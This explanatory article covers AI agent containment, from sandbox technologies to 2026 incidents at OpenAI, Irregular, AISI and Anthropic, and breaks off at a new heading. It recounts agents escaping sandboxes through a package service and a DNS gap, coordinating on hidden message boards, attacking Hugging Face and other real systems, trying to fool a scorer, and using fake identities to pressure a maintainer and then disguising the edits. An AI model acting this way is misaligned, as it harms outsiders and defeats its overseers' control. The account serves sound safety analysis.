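# Layered containment or full isolation for AI agents: where to draw the boundary and who bears the remaining risk

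## What it means to contain an AI agent

Containing an AI agent means limiting what it can read, change and contact. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can execute code, use networks and take many steps without a person directing each one. Computer scientists have worked on confining untrusted programs since the 1970s, and most of the barriers developers now put around agents are older than language models. Unlike an ordinary program, which follows its code, an agent works out its own steps towards a goal, and those steps can include finding a way past the barrier.

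In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing did exactly that, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident sharpened a dispute about where the boundary should run. Some people favour full isolation, which allows no connection from an agent's environment to outside networks. Others favour layered containment, which uses several partial barriers so that one failure does not give the agent free access. They usually add graded access, which sets an agent's reach according to its capability, its task and the evidence about its behaviour. Still others think no barrier suffices unless developers also train and monitor the model's behaviour.

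### The model, the harness and the sandbox

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers surround it with software called a harness, which gives the model a task, reads its reply, runs any command in the reply, returns the result as new text and continues the loop from there. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), uses the term more broadly to include planning, checking outputs and coordinating several agents. Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, finds no settled definition and divides the harness into eight components. Harness design matters because the same model's scores can differ several-fold between harnesses.

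The narrow sense is the useful one for containment because it distinguishes three places. The model runs on servers with specialised chips. The harness may run on those servers, on a laptop or somewhere else. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, which is any restricted environment for an agent's code, whatever technology enforces the restriction. A developer can therefore cut the sandbox off from every network and the agent will still work, as long as the harness is outside and passes text between the sandbox and the model. If the harness is inside too, the sandbox needs at least a connection to the model.

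Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives three reasons to restrict an agent's commands in *How we contain Claude across products*: users may ask for something harmful, through malice or carelessness; models may take harmful actions nobody asked for; and outsiders may attack the agent through its tools, files or network access. Outsiders often use prompt injection, planting instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) says prompt injection has no fix, according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*.

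If a password never enters a sandbox, no command can steal it from there, whether or not anyone is paying attention or can guess why the command is dangerous. The obvious alternative is to have a person approve each step, but people tire of this quickly. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of the requests they saw, and paid less attention to each one as the requests piled up.

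### The problem before AI

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it would not leak the data to the program's owner. The simplest rule that works is total isolation: "A confined program shall make no calls on any other program." Lampson added that this rule was "quite impractical". Programs need the operating system, and even innocent-looking requests to it can carry a message. One program can open and close a file in a pattern that another program detects. It can also vary its load on the machine while an observer tracks how much the machine slows down. This is a covert channel, a path that nobody designed to carry information.

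Lampson's workable version of confinement let a confined program call other programs if those were also confined or if the customer trusted them. Someone then had to find and block the remaining channels through which data could leak, one by one. Where blocking a channel took too many resources, a customer willing to accept some leakage could limit its rate instead. Much of the present argument is similar, because a strict rule is easy to state but hard to apply to services that a program can't do without.

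The principle of least privilege dates from the same period. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Two of their other principles also apply directly to agents. "Fail-safe defaults" means refusing access unless someone has granted it. "Least common mechanism" means sharing as little machinery as possible between users, because every shared mechanism is a potential path from one to another. Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, because nobody knew, or yet knows, how to build a system without flaws.

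### The barriers, from weakest to strongest

Most differences between sandboxes concern the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file or send data, a program must make a system call to the kernel.

**Process restrictions** are rules that the kernel applies to a single running program: which files it may open, which system calls it may make, and whether it may use the network. They add almost no overhead. But the program still calls the same kernel directly as everything else on the machine, which leaves it "only one system call away from host compromise", in the words of the gVisor project's introduction for security researchers. The rules also need careful fitting to each program, because a set loose enough for all programs exposes most of the kernel.

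A **container** packages such restrictions together, so that a program sees its own files and its own list of running programs. It still shares the host's kernel and is easy to misconfigure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built a benchmark of 18 container-escape problems. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes* reports that advanced models, when told to escape, reliably did so if the container had a common configuration mistake. The largest models also solved some moderately difficult problems, though none solved the hardest, and success rates rose when AISI let the models reason for longer. AISI ran each container inside a virtual machine, so a model that escaped the container was still inside the virtual machine.

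A **user-space kernel** is a substitute kernel that sits between a program and the real one. gVisor, the best-known example, is a rewrite of much of Linux that runs as an ordinary application. It handles the sandboxed program's system calls itself and makes only a small, restricted set of its own calls to the host. According to the gVisor project, an attacker would have to defeat both gVisor and the host kernel to escape, and the two share no code. The program still shares the physical processor, so gVisor gives no protection against attacks that read secrets from the processor's side effects. It also doesn't protect anything the operator makes available inside the sandbox.

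A **virtual machine (VM)** has its own complete kernel. A hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several simulated ones, separates that kernel from the host. The VM and the host still share the hardware, the hypervisor and any folder or connection that the operator passes through. gVisor's developers, who offer a rival product, call VMs the gold standard of isolation and object mainly to how much memory they use and how long they take to start.

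These four barriers protect the computer that hosts the agent, but none of them alone protects other people's computers. An agent in a flawless VM with an ordinary internet connection can still attack someone else's server, so "weakest to strongest" is only a rough order. The next three barriers deal with networks, and operators combine them with the first four.

**Network filtering** controls egress, the traffic leaving the sandbox. The strict form blocks everything except an allowlist of approved destinations. The agent can then use any function those destinations offer, which may be much more than the operator intended. Anthropic came to treat each allowlist entry as granting access to every function at that address. A strong sandbox doesn't make up for a careless entry. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that an attacker doesn't need to break out of the sandbox if a vulnerable service is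 reachable over the network.

In an **offline run**, the agent trains or takes a test with no live internet access, often using stored or simulated web pages. The machines may still be on a company network with storage, login systems and other agents, because "offline" describes what the agent is supposed to reach, not how the machines are physically connected.

An **air gap** is the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks. Governments use air gaps for classified networks, and some industrial plants use them for control systems. People, drives, software updates and new equipment still cross the gap. Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers uncovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, and Stuxnet probably reached them on removable drives. The gap did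 make the attack harder. Stuxnet's makers could not steer it over a live connection once it was inside, so they had to build in nearly everything it would need.

### One bug, five boundaries

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix its billing program, which gets invoices wrong in leap years. The agent finds that the repair needs a newer version of a date-handling package, which is on a public registry on the internet. What the agent can do next depends on where the company has set the containment boundary.

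The boundary can be drawn around each command, with the harness restricting what its process can do. The agent can read much of the developer's laptop but can write only in the project folder and has no network access, so a package download fails. The developer can either add the registry to an allowlist or click "allow" to run the command outside the sandbox. If the command runs outside the sandbox, it and any installation script in the package can reach whatever the developer can, including saved passwords, the company network and the whole internet.

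A company can draw the boundary around a machine by giving the agent a VM that contains a copy of the project. The download works, and if the agent wrecks the VM, the company can delete it and start another. The agent can't reach the developer's own files, but it can reach every public server in the world and could send the billing code to any of them.

The boundary can go **around a run's network**, where a run is one attempt at a task, with all the machines it uses. A filter blocks all outbound traffic except to an internal service that supplies copies of public packages. ChatGPT's code environment works roughly this way. In *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, Willison (2026) found that ordinary code could not reach the internet, while package installers could fetch what they needed through curated internal services. The weak point is the package service,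 which has a connection on each side of the boundary if it fetches from the internet on request. OpenAI's sandboxes had that arrangement in July 2026, and the agents got out through the package service. The Stack, a technology news site, contrasted that route with the design of the sandboxes themselves.

If the boundary is drawn around a research cluster (a large group of machines with common storage and management software), the company moves the package service inside, cuts its connection to the internet and has staff check new packages before loading them. If the new version is already there, the agent finishes the job. Otherwise, it waits or writes its own date-handling code. Outsiders are much safer than before, but the cluster's other runs, its stored credentials and any model weights it holds (the numbers that make up a trained model) are not. These are inside the boundary with the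 agent, which could reach them if the inner barriers failed.

The boundary can also be drawn around a whole data centre, with no network connection leaving the building. The developer has to be in the building, and somebody has to carry the package in on a drive and carry the repaired program out. An agent that defeated every inner barrier could reach all the clusters in the building and the servers that run the model, but it would need a person or a device to carry anything out.

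Moving the boundary outwards protects outsiders better but leaves more of the owner's property inside it with the agent. A company can avoid some of this tradeoff by nesting boundaries, such as by running a restricted command in a VM on a filtered network. It can also fully isolate the agent on a single machine by installing the package the agent will need and then switching off the VM's network. That works well when someone has predicted which package that will be.

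### Four settings

The right boundary also depends on what the agent is there to do. In **training**, a model attempts tasks, often in very large numbers, and the developer's software adjusts it based on its scores, so the agent's habits are still changing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes for this work as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, with internet access switched off for some tasks.

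**Evaluation** measures what a model can do, and testers sometimes remove safeguards on purpose to find out. ASD's November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, covers this higher-risk testing and recommends limited permissions, short-lived credentials and rehearsed emergency shutdowns. But making a test realistic can mean loosening restrictions. OpenAI reports that in one July 2026 evaluation, AISI left live internet access on so that agents could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's.

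**Internal use** means a company's own staff using agents to work on its code and research. OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. These agents need access to real systems. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to consider a year earlier.

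**Customer products** bring agents into contact with people the developer doesn't know, and within reach of those people's files and accounts. They can also have more safeguards than tests. The evaluation behind the July intrusion lacked several protections that OpenAI applied to its public products. A single design is unlikely to suit all four settings. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer Ashley Kingscote (2026) thinks an off-the-shelf sandbox may be enough for a coding agent on a laptop, while tests of hacking ability need a system of barriers and monitoring.

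### Blast radius and residual risk

Anthropic splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage a failure could do. The second part is the blast radius, the most harm an agent could do with the access it has. Better training can make the billing agent less likely to misuse an open internet connection, but it doesn't change the blast radius. Closing the connection reduces the blast radius, while giving the agent access to the company's payment system increases it, however well the agent has behaved so far.

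Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen safeguards are in place. For the billing agent in a VM on a filtered network, it includes an undiscovered flaw in the hypervisor or the package service, a malicious package that passed inspection, and a developer who connects the wrong folder. Some of that risk falls on the company, which chose the safeguards and gets the repaired program. The rest falls on customers whose invoices are in that folder, and on the owners of any outside server the agent could reach after an escape, even though those owners had no part in choosing the safeguards.

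## How agents got out of restricted environments in 2026

All sides of the containment dispute argue from the same few incidents, most from the summer of 2026. In the best known, agents broke through a boundary that OpenAI had built and tested, then attacked Hugging Face. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for AI labs, did not realise that some of its supposedly offline test machines could reach the internet. AISI had deliberately connected its machines to the internet. A stronger sandbox might have stopped OpenAI's agents, but it would have made no difference at Irregular or AISI, where agents used the internet access they already had.

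### One permitted service

OpenAI described the design of its sandboxes in a technical report on the incident. Each training or evaluation run had its own container, and separate controls governed what the container could reach. OpenAI intended some runs to have no internet access, while others could read web pages through an internal service called WebCache. Many tasks need extra software packages, but OpenAI did not want containers to contact public registries directly, so it hosted its own copy of Artifactory, a package manager from JFrog. An agent would request a package from Artifactory, which could fetch it over its own internet connection.

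Many runs also shared a single Artifactory login. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents could see traces of other agents' package downloads. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, understands that Artifactory's makers did not specifically design it to keep users' activity separate. So one service connected agents to the internet and to each other, and OpenAI intended neither connection. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of shared mechanism in 1975.

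### From a missing file to an outage

The first incidents occurred in training, when agents were given ordinary tasks they had no legitimate way to finish. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which its sandbox blocked. It tried and failed to reach them through Artifactory, but left a file there. On 12 May another agent was missing a protein database file. It guessed that agents elsewhere might have a copy and left a note in Artifactory that read, according to OpenAI, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

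From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, until Artifactory had become a message board. They could do this with the shared login, without exploiting a software flaw. A German programmers' wiki also served as a message board. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that researchers traced more than 15,000 edits there to OpenAI agents, in an episode dating from May.

By 26 May agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. On the same day, agents in an unrelated run that had WebCache access found six Hugging Face login tokens that their owners had exposed online. They used the tokens to create a repository and a web traffic relay on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion, but it means agents were writing to another company's systems without permission more than six weeks earlier.

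On 26 June agents gained administrator control of Artifactory, and late on 4 July their heavy use brought it down. OpenAI's responders found the takeover the next day. They took the service offline and rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. They removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the routes they knew about. An internal team had seen the board and some of the internet access in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not understand their significance.

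Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached an outside website again. OpenAI had fixed particular flaws but kept the arrangement in which agents with no internet access could connect to a service that had it. The agents found another flaw in that service within about a day. By the afternoon they also had a new message board, this time writing their messages as folder names.

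### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task requires an agent to turn a software weakness into a working attack and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. For the test, OpenAI had switched off its filters against dangerous hacking. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for less of it.

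On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network filter blocked the connection. OpenAI found that the agent got around the filter by going through Artifactory, using an exception the company had made for packages.

The following day an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. On 11 July agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own software to run commands on its production systems. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised worker, a program that processes users' datasets, to administrative or host-level access across several clusters of machines. By 13 July agents had run code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for Hugging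 Face's cloud services, databases and internal messaging.

In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had also used exposed credentials during the incident to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. Agents also took control of an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Modal told OpenAI that the isolation on Modal's platform had held.

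### Two investigations of one intrusion

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its security team concluded from a log of more than 17,000 events that an autonomous agent system had run the attack from start to finish. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The team found no tampering with public models or datasets. When it tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

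On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. At about midday UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory credentials. Agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure had triggered the alert, and they gained administrator access to a research cluster that day. OpenAI treats this activity as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

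On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident response. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role the next day. The alert had come 11 days after agents regained internet access and eight days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems. It might have come later if agents had left OpenAI's own network alone. But Hugging Face's evidence included the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server, so its investigators might have linked the activity to OpenAI themselves.

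### What the agents were after

METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to work at OpenAI for six days. They estimated that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never appeared on the board. The numbers are approximate, and METR warns that the AI agents it relied on heavily to sort the material were often unreliable. But its investigators had the raw messages and about 1,300 full transcripts, so their work is the best outside check on OpenAI's account.

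The agents divided the work. One sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and others passed on parts of their assignments. Some agents read the board and refused to take part, writing in their reasoning that the activity was unethical.

Much of the activity traces back to tasks that agents could not complete. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and some of those may have no solution. OpenAI found that these 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also joined the board more often. This pattern suggests that agents mostly looked for another route when they could not solve a task the intended way, but the figures don't prove that removing the unsolved tasks would have prevented the attack.

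OpenAI and METR at first gave different reasons for the attack. In July, OpenAI thought the agents wanted test solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR found that within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. They then wrongly assumed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the flags, and they spent most of their joint effort trying to fool that check. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked.

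OpenAI's later account is somewhat closer to METR's. OpenAI still considers the search for solutions a main driver, but accepts that most agents already had the right flag. The scorer never made the check the agents were worried about, so days of intrusion did not improve their scores.

According to both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody had told them to attack another company. The hacking tasks don't fully explain this, because the first attempts to get past the sandbox in May began during work on a spreadsheet and a protein file. An organisation therefore can't assume that agents doing harmless work will stay inside the sandbox.

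### Irregular's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, all in an environment that Irregular had built. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions told Claude that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. In fact, a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected to the internet without either company knowing.

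The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden information. In four runs the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one, took credentials from it and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another run Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the sixth run Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

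In the four runs against the real website, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. The newest model, which Anthropic was testing internally, stopped when it reached the same conclusion, but it had already broken in.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the internet access was unintentional and attributes the clash of names to human oversight. The problem affected several of Irregular's customers. OpenAI says that its models, which had also been told there was no internet access, mistook a real website for the simulated target and exploited it. Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its three victims. The companies agree that the connection was already open, which is the most important point for containment.

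Claude did not need to escape the test environment in these incidents, and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to do so. Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The incidents therefore show how easily people can be wrong about whether they have a working barrier, but they provide little evidence of how well one would hold against a capable agent. Irregular and Anthropic had already chosen to run these tests offline, so a stricter written policy would not have helped unless someone had also checked the connection.

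Checking a sample of transcripts would probably have missed the problem. Irregular estimates that such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's earliest cases date from April, but it did not find them until 24 July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

### AISI's deliberate connection

AISI, by contrast, knew its agents were online but did not expect them to use the connection against real people. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to compare two simulated networks. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and allowed open internet access, which had been normal practice in its tests of this kind. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

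In the most serious incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the change. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

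AISI's virtual machines protected the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them. The boundary between the simulated networks and the rest of the internet failed. AISI had decided what it wanted the agents to leave alone, but only their instructions set that limit, with no technical controls to enforce it. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and ruled out several other systems, according to OpenAI, but did not explain how agents could and could not use the open internet.

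The case also suggests that impossible tasks don't fully explain why agents leave their environments. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. In others, AISI notes, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended but still went outside the environment.

The agents again found ways to work together, this time without a shared package service. One left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. Separate sandboxes do little to stop agents from working together if they can all post to the same public website.

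AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, when it saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. The activity had gone unnoticed for up to three days because AISI monitored its systems in general, but nobody was watching the evaluation itself as it ran.

### The gap in OpenAI's filter on 20 September

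Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI tightened its sandboxes after July, but not enough. On 20 September, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's incident report, attributes the escape to a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model reached a public chatbot service.

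Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. An automatic shutdown then failed, and the model continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Afterwards, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

This case is harder to classify than the others. Unlike Irregular, OpenAI had a restriction in place, and the model had to find a way past it. But the filter was incomplete from the start, so the model arguably didn't defeat a sound restriction. OpenAI had cut the time to detection from 11 days in July to 15 minutes, and stopping the agent was now the slower step.

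### The four cases compared

The table's count for the Hugging Face case starts on 8 July, when agents regained internet access. Starting from their first unintended access on 26 May would make it 54 days, although some staff saw signs of that access at the time.

| Case | Intended boundary | Actual connection | Time to detection | Outsiders affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | No internet access; software packages only, through an internal service | The package service had internet access, and agents exploited flaws in it | 11 days | Hugging Face; four accounts on other services; a Modal customer |
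| Irregular, from April | No internet access | Open internet, through a misconfiguration | About three months for the earliest runs | Three organisations in Anthropic's runs; a malicious package also ran on 15 systems |
| AISI, 25–28 July | Attacks only on the simulated networks, enforced by instructions alone | Open internet, by design | Up to three days | GitHub, an open-source maintainer and other GitHub users; AISI found no resulting harm |
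| OpenAI, 20 September | A restricted training network | A gap in the DNS filter | 15 minutes, then two and a half hours before the run ended | The operator of a public chatbot |

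## The case for cutting agents off completely

OpenAI's agents got out through a package service in July and through a gap in a DNS filter in September. Supporters of full isolation would remove such connections rather than try to make them safe. They argue that capable agents search persistently for weaknesses, and that every permitted connection gives them something to search. They add that a boundary with no connections is simpler to specify and check than one with a few, and that a missing connection stops an agent whatever it intends.

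### Why a few connections may be too many

The evidence for persistence goes beyond hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases from evaluations and staff use of Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and found minimal real-world impact. Still, the link-shortening case shows a difficulty with filtering a live web connection, because the agent got around the limit with an ordinary public service.

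Rare behaviour also becomes likely over enough runs. Anthropic found six break-ins in its first review of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer launching 100,000 runs should expect about four break-ins and would have a 1.4% chance of none. The rate came from one vendor's faulty setup, so it may not apply to other tests. The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, but in July OpenAI's agents shared what they found, so one discovery could help hundreds of others.

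Agents can look for a way out through anything the operator leaves connected. An operator who permits ten services has to understand all ten, including their unused functions and undiscovered flaws. Some connections are easy to miss. Looking up a website's address can send a message to an outside machine and bring back an answer, though few people think of it as internet access. Removing nine of the ten services helps, but an agent with plenty of time can concentrate on the one that remains. If the operator removes that one too, the agent has to break the isolation itself.

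A fully isolated environment has one simple rule, that no traffic leaves. Staff can test it by trying to send traffic out from the inside, and any success is a fault. They don't have to judge whether a request was legitimate, as they would with a filter. Irregular's machines, which everyone believed were offline, would have failed this test in seconds.

Anthropic had to work out from transcripts which runs had been online. It later disclosed that its first review had missed a set of runs with internet access. It found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, three months before the earliest it had reported. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents. The reviews could show where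 agents had gone, but they could not prevent access that had already happened.

A test from the inside also covers only the routes the tester thinks of. Removing every network connection still leaves covert channels of the kind Lampson described. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University have made computers with no network connection leak data through fan noise and flickering drive lights. These channels are slow and need a receiver nearby, so they are a much smaller problem than an open port.

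Finally, full isolation doesn't depend on knowing the model's goals. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) concluded that the models in both companies' incidents were focused on completing their assigned evaluations, with no sign of independent goals. Anthropic says the models in the incidents it reported in July had been through safety training, although the filters and monitoring it adds to public products were off. Having no connection would have stopped these agents, and it would also have stopped a hostile one.

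Researchers made this argument long before there were agents to test it on. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) wanted containers in which people could safely test advanced systems without knowing their motives or capabilities. They expected some systems to have reasons to tamper with their tests. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, mostly because of worries about how a test was scored. That motive was less dramatic than many people had in mind, but secure containment was still necessary.

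### Three things people call isolation

"Isolated" can mean at least three things, and a developer can have any one of them without the others.

**No live internet** is what an offline run provides, and it may leave the developer's own systems within the agent's reach.

Giving the agent **no path to other internal systems** protects the developer's code, credentials and model weights, but it doesn't protect outsiders if the agent has an open internet connection.

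A physical air gap removes every outside connection, including those for staff and maintenance software, but it doesn't separate the agent from anything else in the building.

The incidents show that isolating an agent from its developer's systems is a poor substitute for isolating it from everyone else's. Anthropic says that the evaluations behind its July disclosure ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. This protected Anthropic's own systems well, but Claude still broke into other people's. In July OpenAI effectively had neither kind of isolation, and both its own research cluster and Hugging Face were harmed as a result.

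### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in October

Both companies moved towards full isolation in October 2026. Anthropic's change came with its 9 October report on unintended actions. According to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026), the company is extending its removal of live internet access to all internal evaluations, including those that don't involve hacking. That description doesn't cover training, customers' use of Claude or everyday use by Anthropic's staff, although some of the behaviour in the report came from staff use.

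Anthropic also intends the disconnection to be temporary, lasting until its monitoring can effectively detect this kind of behaviour. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) says instead that the company must be able to guarantee control of the agents, which would be far harder to meet. A monitor can detect an unauthorised action without preventing it, as happened at OpenAI in September, when the automatic shutdown failed even though the alarm worked.

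OpenAI announced its change on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The change applies to frontier models, the company's most advanced, and mainly to reinforcement learning, in which models train on scored attempts at tasks. All of that training now takes place in what OpenAI calls an "offline world", and most evaluations also run without access to the live internet. OpenAI distinguishes these research settings from customers' use of its released models, partly because a model in development may not have finished its safety and alignment training.

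Instead of the live web, agents get a stored version (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*), made up of pages that OpenAI has indexed and saved in advance. They can search and browse these pages and practise using web applications. Unlike a filtered connection, the stored web gives an agent nobody to write to. A saved page might contain login tokens like those that OpenAI's agents found in May, but an agent that stays inside the offline environment has nowhere to use them.

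Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI's frontier models will no longer have internet access during training. The computers they run on are still connected. OpenAI says it needs outside connections to run and monitor experiments, and can't currently disconnect the whole infrastructure physically. It therefore uses layered containment to enforce something like full isolation for the agents. Sandboxes, virtual machines, monitoring and network controls keep agents away from the remaining connections, and OpenAI also limits outbound traffic and unauthorised movement between internal systems.

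The table compares what each company adopted.

| Kind of isolation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet | All internal evaluations, until monitoring improves | All frontier reinforcement learning and most evaluations |
| No path to other internal systems | No access to sensitive systems or customer data in the evaluations it reported on in July | Partial: controls on movement between systems, which the company tests with attacking agents |
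| Physical air gap | Not part of the October change | No; the infrastructure keeps outside connections |

To test its new boundary, OpenAI built an isolated copy of its research infrastructure and had its strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra Cyber, attack it. The models tried to reach the internet, bypass internal permissions and pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI gave them source code, configuration details and information about possible weaknesses. In some tests, OpenAI assumed that an agent had already taken over the host machine and checked whether the outer network would still stop the agent.

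OpenAI reports that a demanding test revealed escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication across isolated tasks. Staff reproduced the problems, confirmed the fixes and continued testing. OpenAI had resumed frontier training on 1 October, after improving its monitoring and shutdown systems. METR's review, published the day before OpenAI's announcement, covered the monitoring OpenAI used in July and did not assess the later improvements.

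Someone who favours an air gap could reasonably cite these results. OpenAI knew what it was defending against, and its models still got past its defences. The results also show how much work remains after a company decides to keep its agents offline, because someone has to defend any outside connection the building still has.

Neither company presents isolation as a permanent answer. Anthropic's decision to cut agents off depends on the state of its monitoring. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasons are the current limits of alignment research, monitoring systems and internet infrastructure security. Both companies are saying they can't yet trust the alternatives, which is a weaker claim than saying isolation would be best even if the alternatives worked.

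### RAND's highest security level

Two years before these incidents, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed something much closer to an air gap, in order to stop people from stealing models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional opportunists, level 3 criminal groups and insiders, and level 4 the standard operations of leading state hacking organisations. Level 5, or SL5, should stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable such organisations.

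For SL5, RAND called for completely isolated networks for training and research that use the weights, physical limits on how much data could leave, and hardware that would let people use a model but not copy it. RAND thought that security against the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years. Since 2025, the SL5 Task Force has been trying to turn SL5 into requirements that developers can build to. OpenAI still has some outside connections, so it doesn't have the fully isolated training network that RAND described.

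An SL5 facility would contain agents better than anything either company announced in October, but not all of its defences against theft would work against an agent. The limit on outgoing data, for example, helps prevent theft because copying a terabyte of model weights over a one-megabit-per-second line would take about 93 days, which gives the owner a good chance to notice. But an agent attacking an outside company needs to send only commands and passwords, and a password would take less than a thousandth of a second, so a slow connection is little protection. To stop such an attack, the operator needs a line that carries nothing outwards, or a person who reads what goes out.

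Isolated networks also put agents and weights inside the same outer boundary. RAND's concern with insiders is relevant to agents too, because an agent that can run code near the weights is in some ways an insider. A developer following RAND's proposal would still need to separate the agents from the weights within the facility.

### What still has to cross the boundary

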